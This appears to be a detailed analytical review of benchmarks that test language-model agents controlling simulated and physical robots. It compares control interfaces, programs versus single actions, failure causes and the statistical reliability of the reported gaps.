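EmbodiedLab traced each failed run at T0 to its first decisive error, the earliest uncorrected mistake that made success impossible. Errors in acting on the apparatus accounted for 62% to 80% of each agent's failures. Errors in observing, such as misreading a digit, accounted for 8% to 23%, and errors in working out the result for at most 25%.

Contact problems (grasps slipping, parts tipping over and fingers missing keys) caused 45% to 62% of failures for the four weaker agents and 19% to 28% for the three strongest. The strongest agents' other acting errors were mostly collisions and parts put down in the wrong place.

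Two features of the method raise the share of failures attributed to acting. First, a run with a correct, well-supported answer counts as an acting failure if the agent didn't restore the bench. Even the three strongest agents restored it in only 55% to 79% of the runs that reached that stage. Second, searching for the first error in a run favours errors made early in the experiment, because an agent that drops the lens, for example, can't go on to misread the scale.

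To see what would happen later in such runs, the designers removed parts of the work from five of the tasks. In one condition, they gave the agent a handout with the method and formulas. In another, they gave it tools that never failed and carried out every physical operation, such as moving a part to a named place.

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
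|---|---|---|---|
| everything (T0) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| operate the apparatus and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| calculate from readings given as text (27 tasks) | 96% | 96% | 100% |

These agents knew enough science for the tasks, but knowing the method didn't help them while they had to move things themselves. When tools did the moving, success rose by 70 to 80 points. Each figure except those in the last row probably comes from ten runs, so this gain is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek did slightly worse when they had the handout as well as the tools, but each drop amounts to one run.

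This is a very large interface effect, and it shows why the small change from T0 to T1 is poor evidence that the interface doesn't matter. T1 handled depth and path planning, but the agents were failing at grasping and placing. An interface that handled those two actions solved most of the problem.

### What stayed the same at every level

The three levels differ in how much help the agent gets, but the camera views are the same at each. The agents also acted through code at every level, so the results don't show how they would have done with one action per reply. The grounds for failure don't include a count of invalid actions, so there was no invalid-action limit.

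T1 also changes several things at once. It adds depth, the outlining tool and a planner that lets the agent specify where the hand should go instead of setting joint angles. If one of these helped and another got in the way, the combined result would not show it. EmbodiedLab has no comparison like Bai and colleagues' test of Claude Code, in which changing only the form of the gripper command had a much larger effect.

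The skill library has not been tested on the strongest agents. Claude Opus 5.5 has fewer problems with contact than DeepSeek does, so it might gain less from the library. But it still fails some runs because of misplaced parts, so it might also gain a lot.

### Whether a test should require native control

Peng and colleagues argue that high-level commands differ too much from the real world. A real robot can't teleport, but it may well have software that walks it to the desk. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the language model directs Spot, a four-legged robot, through existing functions for navigation and arm movement. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* compares the model to a human operator with a tablet, who gives high-level direction while Spot handles the details.

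In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) describe state-of-the-art robotic systems as dividing the work in the same way, with a language model reasoning about the task and a separate model trained on robot movement controlling the body. They tested only the language model, using a robot vacuum cleaner that needs little detailed motor control. The best models scored only 40%, so a test can be hard even without native control.

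The premise that deployment needs native control is therefore weak as a description of today's robots, though it may be getting stronger. Phillip Isola's essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that newer models are starting to overcome the weaknesses usually given as reasons to keep language models from full control: slow replies, poor spatial sense and a weak understanding of physical cause and effect.

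Chu and colleagues' results support Isola. With only the robot's own software interface, documents and basic starter tools, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on one manipulation benchmark and 87.0% on another. Chu and colleagues suspect that the elaborate helpers in earlier systems mostly made up for weak agents. "Native" has yet another meaning here, since the agent had depth images and the robot's existing motion controllers. The simulator also paused while the agent was thinking, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen.

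The other argument for native control, that helpers hide weaknesses, has better support. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write robot programs with commands at several levels, from ready-made functions for whole manoeuvres to basic tools for finding objects and solving joint angles. Average success rose as the commands became more abstract. Fu and colleagues warn that high-level commands impose a ceiling that "masks failures in low-level reasoning", and propose judging general-purpose agents mainly on the basic ones. EmbodiedLab shows such masking clearly, since DeepSeek with the skill library scores 40.0%, the same as GPT-6 Astra without it.

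Predefined helper functions can also limit a capable agent. In a task that involves fitting a nut over a peg, three earlier systems with predefined functions succeeded in 0% to 9% of attempts, while the agent tested by Chu and colleagues succeeded every time. It could read the forces on the arm, which the predefined functions didn't provide. It also used a newer model, so not all of the difference comes from the interface.

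*ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, argues against native control. Its agents explore a simulated home to answer questions, such as which of two objects is larger, and handle objects through commands like "pick up" and "pour". With low-level control, an agent could also fail because a grasp slipped or its position drifted, and a tester would struggle to tell whether its reasoning or its movement was at fault. The five-task experiment in EmbodiedLab supports this argument. DeepSeek scored 0% under native control, yet it could plan and interpret most of the same experiments when something else moved the parts.

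High-level commands don't remove every such problem. In ESI-Bench, an agent that gives an invalid reply gets one more chance, and a second invalid reply uses up a step. Trying to pick up something out of reach also counts against the agent, on the grounds that it chose the action.

High-level and native control also differ less than their labels suggest. ESI-Bench calls its commands high-level, but its agents move forward and turn much as they do in NativeEmbodied, and in both benchmarks the agent picks up an object with a single command. The controls differ mostly in whether the model sets the distance and angle. Neither benchmark tests the grasping that caused many failures in EmbodiedLab.

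Opponents of native control can add that a model need not supply skills the robot already has, which is true as long as those skills cover the task. Chu and colleagues compared their agent, which wrote its own control programs, with an earlier system that combined a coding agent with a learned movement model. On multi-step kitchen tasks of kinds included in the movement model's training data, the earlier system succeeded in 61.0% of attempts and their agent in 26.3%. On new kinds of task, the earlier system fell to 13.8%, while their agent scored 28.1%. A native test would therefore mostly measure unneeded ability if the robot has a fixed set of chores, but if it has to deal with unfamiliar jobs, the test measures an ability that the supplied skills can't be relied on to provide.

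The natural response is to test agents with both low-level and high-level commands, and neither side really objects. ESI-Bench describes a low-level version of its test as a complementary direction, and Fu and colleagues include both kinds of command in their benchmark. Their comparison showed that, with feedback over several decision rounds, agents using basic commands could match agents using high-level ones, a result that testing only one level would have missed.

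The two measurements are most useful when they cover the same tasks and models, because the gap between them then estimates how much of the failure comes from control. The main obstacle is cost. One run at T0 in EmbodiedLab took an average of 977 to 4,009 tool calls, depending on the agent, and 20 to 100 million input tokens, though nearly all of those came from a cache. A tester who can't afford to run every task at both levels could run a sample, which should include the strongest agents. EmbodiedLab left those agents out at T2, so a company whose robot already has good grasping skills can't tell from its results whether Claude Opus 5.5 would keep its lead.

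## Anthropic's robot tests: several levels of control over many robot bodies

Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman et al., July 2026) varied the controls of several kinds of robot, from a pendulum to a humanoid, whereas EmbodiedLab used only one kind. Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models, six of them Anthropic's.

### Bodies, controls and attempts

The study has four levels of control. Under direct control, the model chooses each low-level action, such as the torque for every motor. Under programmatic control, it writes a Python program that runs the robot. At a third level, it trains a controller by reinforcement learning. It designs a reward and a small neural network, and the network improves by trial and error in simulation. At the highest level, the model sends commands to a controller that other people have trained.

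| Body | Levels of control | What the model received | What the testers measured | Trials per model and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, hopper and TwinFlipper | direct, program, own training | mostly sensor readings | balance, speed, time the ball spent in the air | 35 |
| Go2 robot dog, 12 joints | direct, program, own training | mostly sensor readings | standing up, balance, walking (program only) | 35 |
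| G1 humanoid, 29 joints | direct, program, own training | mostly sensor readings | standing up, balance | 35 |
| Go2 with a ready-made walking controller | speed and turning commands | forward camera | success or progress on eleven navigation tasks | 100 |
| Franka robot arm | direct (gripper movements) | images, force readings | completed tasks, plus touching and grasping | 200 |
| Franka arm with a ready-made controller | accept, change or replace each proposed action | images, proposed action | the same | 200, or 36 on new tasks |
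| Physical Go2 | navigation | camera | informal observation | a few runs |

Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game, so that no model could have been trained on it. The arm tasks come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Some settings had 50 trials instead of 35.

A model had an hour and a half to train a controller for the simple bodies and four hours for the dog or humanoid. Berman and colleagues give no step budget for the other tests and no rule for invalid replies. They refer readers to a code repository that they had not yet released, so readers cannot tell how many of the failed attempts ended because they reached a limit.

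### Why a robot dog can't wait for a reply

When the model controls the Go2 directly, it reads the state of the body and replies with a command for each motor. Those commands suit only the posture the model chose them for, so when the body begins to tip, the model has to correct them quickly or the robot falls.

Berman and colleagues estimate that this requires about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Language models that don't reason before replying make 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, in which time the robot dog needs 200 to 400. An unsupported body drops 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so the dog could hit the floor long before the first reply arrived. With high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per reply.

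The testers therefore paused the simulator while the model replied. Balancing for two seconds at 83 decisions a second would take about 166 replies, or 7 to 14 minutes of waiting at the speeds above. This method would not work on a physical Go2, so the scores for direct control of legged robots indicate what these models might do if their replies were instant.

A program removes the wait. A simple one might set the torque τ at each joint with a standard formula:

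τ = k₁(θ* − θ) − k₂ω

Here θ is the joint's angle, θ* the desired angle and ω the joint's turning speed. The first term pushes the joint towards its target and the second damps the movement. A computer can repeat this calculation hundreds of times a second. The model is slower, so it picks the targets and the constants k₁ and k₂ beforehand, and it can revise them after a fall. A controller trained by reinforcement learning divides the work in the same way, but uses a neural network instead of the formula.

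The ready-made walking controller takes over still more, moving the legs itself while the model sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. A late reply from the model might then make the robot miss a turn instead of fall.

Reply time can't fully explain the poor results of direct control, though, because the testers removed it by pausing the simulator. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that balanced the dog about as well as the best Claude models' programs did, but they did far worse when they set the motors themselves. Choosing a long series of consistent numbers seems to be a separate difficulty from knowing how to balance a robot.

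### Where a higher level helped

Berman and colleagues show most scores only in charts, but their text and captions establish the main differences.

| Task | Direct control | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| TwinFlipper | all models poor | GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good controller |
| Go2, balance | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lasted nearly two seconds; GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind | with a program, all five did about equally well |
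| Go2, standing up | Opus 4.6 failed | stronger models did reasonably well |
| G1, standing up | no successes | no successes |
| Arm, 40 standard tasks | Mythos Preview 5.5%, Opus 4.6 second, many models 0% | every model much better; Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ahead of Mythos Preview |

The ranking of the models changed in several cases depending on how they controlled the robot. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model overall, led the arm test under direct control but fell behind two older Claude models when the models had a ready-made controller. GPT-5.4 played TwinFlipper poorly until it could train a controller to play for it.

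More abstract control also did not always improve performance. On the simple bodies, nearly all models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote a program. Training requires a model to design the reward and the network and to manage long runs, any of which can go wrong.

Models could not make the humanoid stand up, either by writing a program or by training a controller. Berman and colleagues conclude that on the hardest bodies models "only get traction" when a pretrained controller handles the physics. That is plausible, but they describe no test in which a model steered the humanoid through such a controller.

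*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. A model directs a simulated human body with commands such as "walk" or "turn", each producing half a second of movement, and the simulator keeps the body balanced. The task is to find a piece of furniture, go to it and sit on it. The best of nine models succeeded in 16.8% of episodes. The models usually recognised the furniture once it was in view, but they lost track of where the body was and whether it had reached the furniture.

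The Go2 had much the same trouble with its walking controller. Across the eleven navigation tasks, Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its maximum reasoning setting and 40.2 at a low one. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 with no reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens or its maximum setting, so Mythos Preview's lead depended on how long it could reason. Giving the model the robot's heading in degrees raised the score of every configuration tested.

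Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The choice of camera therefore changes the measured gaps between these models, even when they all use the same one.

A small tool made a larger difference on the arm. It let the model move a red cross over the gripper's camera image and ask which object lay there and how far away it was. With this tool and the same direct controls, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Depth maps and labelled outlines had little effect, although they contain similar information. The models apparently needed precise information about a single point more than additional images.

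### First attempts and later ones

The number of tries also affected the comparison between models. On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, first attempts were about equally good across most models, and the older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very slightly ahead of later ones. The later models pulled ahead when they could try again, because they learned more from their failures. (Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts were already good.)

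Only a few models balanced the robot dog reliably on the first attempt, and the testers reset the simulation after each attempt. The best score from several attempts helps predict whether a model can develop a controller in simulation, but it would be a poor guide to how the model performs the first time it is connected to a physical robot.

### Separating the model from its controller

The ready-made controller for the arm was *MolmoAct* (2025), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Its developers reported 86.6% success on LIBERO when it ran on its own. A language model that accepted every action MolmoAct proposed should therefore score about the same, even with no knowledge of robotics.

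The model's contribution is the combined score minus the controller's own score. On the 40 standard tasks, this was negative for every model. Mythos Preview lowered the score more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overruled the controller too often. The large rise from direct control to supervised control therefore mostly reflects the ability of the controller, *MolmoAct*, and the differences between models on these tasks largely reflect how often they overruled it.

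To test judgment as well as deference, Berman and colleagues added three tasks that the *MolmoAct* controller could never complete by itself, so any success would be an improvement over the controller alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat this baseline of zero, but a single success in 36 trials would be enough to do so. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually followed the controller's suggestions on the standard tasks but did so much less often on the new ones, where the suggestions were bad. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed them at roughly the same rate on both, so they seem not to have distinguished good suggestions from bad ones.

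Some of the loss on standard tasks might come from the way the two systems were connected. *MolmoAct*'s developers let it carry out eight actions between observations, whereas here a language model could step in on every action. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found that the LIBERO scores of π0.5, another arm controller, changed by 7.2 to 14.4 points depending on whether it carried out five or 50 actions at a time. Berman and colleagues don't give this setting for their baseline. Running the same loop with a dummy supervisor that accepts everything would show how much of the loss is due to the language models' decisions.

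When a model writes or trains its own controller, the result can be credited to the model, although it measures programming and experiment design more than moment-to-moment control. When a model uses the walking controller, it should be credited for navigation but not for balance, which the controller handles.

### Much higher scores on the same arm tasks

By November 2026, direct control of the arm had improved greatly. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO without a pretrained controller or perception tools. It succeeded in 49.3% of episodes at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum effort, compared with 5.5% for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test.

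The models are newer, but the controls also differ. In Tang and colleagues' test, the model gives a movement in centimetres and radians, and conventional software moves the arm until it arrives or something blocks it. When they trained their own model, episodes took about 20 decision rounds, whereas Berman and colleagues describe tasks that take hundreds of commands or more. Nobody can say how much of the gain comes from the larger movements without a run of Mythos Preview under the newer rules.

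Reasoning made no major difference to the Claude models on the arm in Berman and colleagues' study, but in Tang and colleagues' study it added 31 points for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues' own model, trained from Qwen3.8-27B, had a success rate of 21.9% at low reasoning effort and 74.4% at the effort used in training. That model also had a limit of 256,000 tokens, which ended a third of its episodes on the longest tasks.

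More reasoning slows the trained model's replies. On very fast hardware, it needs about 4.3 seconds per decision at the higher reasoning effort and 1.1 seconds at the lower. These delays are workable for a robot arm that stays still between commands. A falling robot dog would need about 90 decisions within 1.1 seconds, so a program or trained controller would still have to balance it. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola also lists the delay between commands as a remaining limitation, though he expects engineers to overcome it.

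Berman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the model's response delay counted in their arm test. They refer to a paused simulator in the main text but state in the appendix that they did not pause it for the arm. Either way, the delay should matter much less for the arm than for the legged robots, because a plate doesn't move while the model generates a response.

### The physical robot and Anthropic's role

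On the physical Go2, models tried to find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet away. They often stopped too far from it, as they had in simulation. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Berman and colleagues give no success rates for these runs, so the runs illustrate the simulated results but don't measure how well those results carry over to the physical robot.

A month earlier, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on writing software for a physical robot dog. In three trials, the model connected to the camera and lidar sensor, wrote a control program and completed two other tasks in an average of about 12 minutes. A human team using an older Claude model had needed almost four and a half hours. Opus 4.7 then failed to make the robot bring back a beach ball, which required constant small corrections. The model did not control the motors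 directly in any of these tasks.

Both studies come from Anthropic, which chose the tasks and decided which results to explain in the text. The Claude models ran through Anthropic's software and the others through outside services, some of which didn't let users turn reasoning off. Some comparisons of visual aids cover only Claude models. A company may also benefit from making its models look capable, or dangerous enough to justify its safety work.

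There are still reasons to take the results seriously. All models had the same prompt templates, and the testers avoided a service that would have limited the number of images for OpenAI's models. They also reported that GPT-5.4 trained the best TwinFlipper controllers and that their own strongest model interfered too much with *MolmoAct*. Outsiders need the code and the full scores to check the rankings properly.

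The design has another limitation, which independent testing wouldn't fix. Bai and colleagues point out that the study varies both the level of the commands and whether the model writes programs, but doesn't test matched combinations of the two. When a program balances the dog better than direct commands do, it is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from faster corrections and how much from planning the whole movement in advance.

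## RUIBench: thirteen interfaces to the same robot

Bai and colleagues released RUIBench in November 2026 to separate two factors that Anthropic's robot tests had varied together. Twelve of its interfaces combine one of six kinds of command with either one action per reply or a program. In the thirteenth, the agent chooses for itself.

Everything else stays the same across interfaces. The agent has the same cameras and 24 tools for tasks such as finding an object in an image, taking notes or checking whether the arm can reach a spot. It has to estimate object positions from slightly noisy depth images because it never sees the simulator's true positions.

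### Thirty tasks in five groups

| Group (six tasks each) | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | knowledge it already has | solve the Tower of Hanoi |
| In-context learning | a video or picture it has just seen | play a tune back on a xylophone |
| Discovery | physical exploration | find the lightest of three coins with a balance |
| Dynamic interaction | quick reactions | carry three ducklings across a road while the light is green |
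| Contact-rich manipulation | fine corrections while touching something | screw in a bulb until the lamp lights |

Bai and colleagues used a scripted program to check that the tasks depend on the information they are supposed to test. The program succeeded in all 70 sample attempts, but in only six when it had to ignore the demonstration, everything after the first image, or changes partway through.

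The harness ends an attempt only when the agent declares the task complete, gives up or hits a limit, even if the robot has already reached the goal. A scorer then checks the recorded positions of the objects and whether the agent followed the rules of the task, so an agent that moves the rings to the correct peg but makes one illegal move fails. Like W in VIGIL, the score doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

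Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra each attempted every task in five layouts under all 13 interfaces, for a total of 150 attempts per agent with each interface.

### Eight seconds for every reply

Bai and colleagues timed 4,067 replies from three frontier models. About three quarters took eight seconds or less, so they set the fixed delay at eight seconds per reply. The robot holds still during the delay.

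Some events in the dynamic tasks last only 16 to 20 seconds, long enough for about two replies. An agent that sends one action at a time can respond and perhaps correct itself once. If the event begins while a reply is under way, the agent may not manage even that. A program can wait for the event and react to it without another reply.

The results by group fit this explanation:

| Group | Claude Code, one action | Claude Code, program | Codex, one action | Codex, program |
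|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 86% | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| In-context learning | 52% | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Discovery | 66% | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| Dynamic interaction | 63% | 79% | 52% | 68% |
| Contact-rich manipulation | 53% | 48% | 66% | 61% |

Programs raised both agents' success in the dynamic tasks by 16 points. Codex's average gain from programs came entirely from these tasks, since its small changes elsewhere add up to a slight loss. With a two-second delay, an agent could reply eight to ten times during the same event, and programs might then have a much smaller advantage. The testers didn't vary the delay, so the size of this effect is unknown.

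Every task has a budget of replies, and its time limit is that number multiplied by the eight-second delay, up to 30 minutes. The published time limits imply budgets from 30 replies, for putting a named doll to bed, to at least 225, for hitting toy moles. Movement presumably counts toward the time limit too, so agents should usually run out of time before they run out of replies.

All interfaces have the same limits, but the agent uses them up much faster with some than with others. With fixed-size nudges, one per reply, Claude Code typically needed 37 replies, with almost five minutes of delay. With programs that gave absolute positions, it needed 11 replies, with about a minute and a half of delay.

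Bai and colleagues don't report how many attempts a limit ended, but their figures on completion claims give an upper bound. In 390 attempts per agent, covering one layout of each task, Claude Code declared the task complete 94.6% of the time and Codex 91.8%. The limits therefore ended at most 21 of Claude Code's attempts (about 5%) and 32 of Codex's (about 8%). In some of those, the agent probably gave up instead.

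The same percentages imply that all of these attempts failed, so neither agent completed a task without reporting it. Requiring a report, which lowered some models' scores in VIGIL by many points, would not have changed either agent's success rate here.

### Testing the headline result

| Kind of command | Claude Code, one action | Claude Code, program | Codex, one action | Codex, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
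| Joint angles | 66.0% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Shift or turn by a chosen amount | 62.7% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Fixed-size nudge | 45.3% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Absolute position | 75.3% | 72.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Point in the image | 61.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Named skill | 73.3% | 69.3% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Average | 64.0% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 72.8% |

With free choice of interface, Claude Code scored 77.3% and Codex 80.7%.

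Bai and colleagues emphasise that changing only the interface raised Claude Code's rate from 45.3% to 80.7%, while the two agents differed by only 2.1 points on average. They give no error bars for these rates. The following check is this report's own calculation from their published figures.

If the 150 attempts behind each rate were independent, the standard error would be √(p(1 − p)/150), where p is the true success rate. For p = 0.7, that is 3.7 points. If all 13 interfaces were equally good, the best and worst results would still differ by about 3.3 standard errors on average, or 12 points. Claude Code's gap of 35 points is almost three times as large, which is too large to be due to chance. The true gap is probably a little smaller, though, because the best of 13 results tends to be a lucky one and the worst an unlucky one.

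The same calculation gives a different result for Codex, whose scores on the twelve fixed interfaces ranged from 64.0% to 76.0%. Twelve equally good interfaces would produce this 12-point spread on average.

This slightly overstates the role of chance, because every interface had the same tasks, and chance matters less on tasks that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If Codex solved half the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 49% of the time, its average would be about the same, but the expected spread would fall to 10 points. Some of the twelve interfaces may therefore suit Codex better than others, but the data don't show which.

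There is better evidence that free choice helped Codex. It scored 80.7% with free choice, nine points above its average on the fixed interfaces. The difference is more than two standard errors, and the testers had singled out this one condition from the start.

Comparing the gap between interfaces with the 2.1-point difference between agents is somewhat unfair, because the first is the widest gap and the second is an average. With individual interfaces, the difference between agents ranges from a 27-point lead for Codex with single nudges to a 10.7-point lead for Claude Code with programs that shift the gripper by a chosen amount. Both agents average 72.2% over the twelve interfaces other than single nudges, so that one interface accounts for the entire average difference between them.

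It also widens the headline range considerably. Without it, Claude Code's scores run from 61.3% to 80.7%, a spread of 19 points. That is still more than chance would normally produce, but only slightly more than half the headline range.

*JustRUA* also tested GPT-6 Astra, on a different set of simulated tasks. The model scored 38.0 out of 100 with absolute positions, 33.9 with relative movements and 34.6 with named skills. The study estimates the noise in such a score at 2.6 points, so neither gap from absolute positions is clear by itself. But GPT-6 Astra did worse with relative movements than with absolute positions in both studies. *JustRUA* suggests this is because every coordinate the model reads is absolute, so a relative command requires an extra subtraction.

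### What the agents put in their programs

Claude Code's average gain from programs, 11 points, is about five standard errors. Codex's gain of 2.7 points is little more than one.

Claude Code's programs contained 3.3 robot actions on average, 58% of them had loops, and 54% looked at the scene again after acting. Codex's programs contained 0.9 actions on average, and its typical program was a single line. Writing programs cut Claude Code's typical attempt from 30 replies to 12 and its average cost from $1.40 to $0.77. Codex could also combine actions but seldom did, and its typical attempt fell only from 25 replies to 23.

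Programs helped Claude Code most with commands that achieve little in one reply. Its scores rose by 27 points with fixed-size nudges and by 18 points each with chosen shifts and image points. With absolute positions and named skills, its scores fell by three or four points, which could easily be chance. Those commands had already given it the best results with one action per reply, and they left less for a program to improve.

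GPT-6 Astra does not always write one-line programs in Codex. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), its Codex programs averaged 2.1 actions across 700 other simulated tasks. The commands included learned movement skills and some tasks came with written guides, either of which could have encouraged longer programs. Still, models seem to differ in how freely they program robots. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined code that agents wrote before a run and revised afterwards, and found that 18% of Opus 5.5's lines were new, compared with at most 7% of GPT-6 Astra's.

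GPT-6 Astra gained more with these longer programs. Its success rate was 63.1% when it used the robot's functions through separate tool calls and 71.7% when it combined the same functions in programs. It solved 96 tasks only with programs and 36 only with tool calls.

The limit on decision rounds could account for most of the programs' net lead of 60 tasks. Both versions had the same number of rounds, 40 for most tasks and 100 for the longest, but a program can carry out several movements in one round. In 52 of the 96 tasks that only programs solved, the tool-calling agent had used up its rounds. More rounds would surely have let it finish some of them.

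Si and colleagues attribute the difference in about a quarter of the other 44 tasks to a learned movement skill that happened to work in one run and fail in the other. In most of the rest, both agents met the same setback, such as a dropped object, but the programming agent worked out its own recovery while the other agent repeated the skill or stopped.

Written instructions also changed the comparison. On a set of two-armed tasks without learned skills, the agent that wrote programs scored 68.8% and the tool-calling agent scored 42.8% when both had operating guides. Without the guides, they scored 66.4% and 60.4%. The guides apparently hurt the tool-calling agent overall, and using them increased the measured effect of the interface from six points to 26.

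### Fewer replies or better feedback

Writing a program lets an agent act with fewer replies, and also lets it check the scene between movements. To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues gave Claude Code an intermediate form, in which a program could act, wait and stop but not look. The results of all its actions came back only at the end. They tested three kinds of command (shifts of a chosen size, fixed-size nudges and points in the image) in 90 attempts per form.

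| Form | Success | Typical number of replies | Failures with a claim of completion | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 57.8% | 29 | 27 | 11 |
| Several actions without looking | 65.6% | 16.5 | 24 | 7 |
| Full program | 75.6% | 14 | 19 | 3 |

The last two columns are counts worked out from the published percentages.

Bai and colleagues conclude that combining actions helps and that feedback inside the program helps further. Their data support the total gain better than either separate gain. Together, the two changes add 16 successes in 90 attempts, roughly two and a half standard errors. Combining actions accounts for seven of those successes and feedback for the other nine, and either gain alone could be mostly chance.

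The results by group make the division more believable, although each rate comes from only 18 attempts. Success on in-context learning tasks rose from 33% to 67% when the agent could combine actions, and looking brought no further gain. This makes sense for a task such as playing back a tune, where the agent knows the whole sequence in advance. In the discovery tasks, where the next action depends on what the robot finds, success rose from 67% to 72% with combined actions and to 89% with full programs. Neither improved success on contact-rich tasks.

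The limits also appear to have contributed, judging by the failure counts. Failures without a claim of completion, which include every attempt that ran out of time or replies, fell from 11 to three. If all eight of the avoided failures became successes because programs use less of the budget, they would account for half the gain. Half is an upper bound, because the agent probably gave up in some of the 11. Repeating the one-action condition with twice the time limit would show how much of the benefit comes from better control.

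### A small model trained for each interface

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, succeeded in 1.9% of attempts across the twelve fixed interfaces. Its success rate was highest with named skills, at 6.7%, and zero with absolute positions.

Bai and colleagues then trained a separate version for each interface on 300 successful attempts, most of which came from scripted programs. Average success rose to 27.3%, but results varied widely by interface. With one action per reply, the trained versions reached 46.7% with absolute positions, 41.3% with named skills and 35.3% with image points, where the model can name a target without working out the movement. Success stayed between 12.7% and 21.3% with joint angles, chosen shifts and nudges.

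The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.7% with absolute positions, about the same as Claude Code's 45.3% with single nudges. A tester who gave the two models these different interfaces could therefore have reported that the small model matches a frontier agent. When both models used the same interface, Claude Code led by 29 points with absolute positions and by 25 with nudges.

Programs lowered the small model's average from 29.6% to 25.1%. Only joint-angle commands showed a clear gain, from 12.7% to 22.0%. Attempts using these commands were also the longest, with a median of 53 replies with one action at a time and 37.5 with programs. Twelve of the 30 tasks allow 60 replies or fewer, so saving replies may have mattered more here than it did for the frontier agents.

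The training tasks were the same kinds as the test tasks but had different layouts, so part of the improvement comes from learning the tasks themselves. Si and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether a small model can learn an interface. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on nine tabletop tasks and tested it on other tasks, most of which used different robots and simulators. Its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%.

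Before training, the model typically wrote nine programs in one reply without waiting for the result of the first, and 52.7% of its attempts ended because it had used up its allowance of programs. After training, it wrote one program, read the result and continued, and that share fell to 10.5%. The robot's movement functions were the same throughout, so much of what the model learned was probably how to pace itself within the interface and its limits.

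### 650 attempts on a real arm

Bai and colleagues repeated five of the tasks, one from each group, on a physical robot arm. Both agents used all 13 interfaces in five layouts, with the same budgets as in simulation but in real time. A human operator judged success.

| | Claude Code, simulation | Claude Code, real robot | Codex, simulation | Codex, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 66.7% | 42.0% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
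| Programs | 90.0% | 36.0% | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Free choice | 100.0% | 44.0% | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| All interfaces | 80.0% | 39.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |

Claude Code's 23-point advantage from programs in simulation did not carry over to the real arm, where programs were six points behind on the same five tasks. With 150 real attempts in each form, six points is about one standard error, so the results don't show that programs are worse on hardware.

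The simulated figures in this comparison rest on only 30 attempts for each form and five for free choice. Five successes out of five are weak evidence of a true rate near 100%, so the size of the fall from 100% to 44% with free choice is uncertain.

A domino task suggests why programs lost their advantage. With single shifts of the gripper, Claude Code took 27 replies to set up a row that toppled correctly. With a program built from the same command, it finished placing the dominoes after five replies, but the chain broke at the first domino. Position errors averaged 0.5 to 0.7 centimetres in simulation, whereas on the real robot the two cameras' estimates of the same object's position sometimes differed by 1.5 centimetres. Errors that large make a fixed plan riskier and a second look more useful. The advantage of programs in simulation may therefore depend partly on the accuracy of the simulated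 sensors, which testers could check by adding more noise.

A program can also respond to new camera images as it runs. In a version of "Simon Says" where the target moves while the agent is preparing its reply, agents did poorly with most interfaces. But Codex succeeded in all five layouts with programs that tracked the target in the camera image and followed it.

Commands to shift by a chosen amount did best on the real arm for both agents, at 54% for Claude Code and 66% for Codex, although Codex had done relatively badly with them in the full simulated test. With 50 attempts per figure, six equally good kinds of command would typically show a gap of about 17 points between best and worst by chance, and the observed gaps were 22 and 14. The agreement between the agents is suggestive, but this evidence alone is too weak to justify choosing a control interface.

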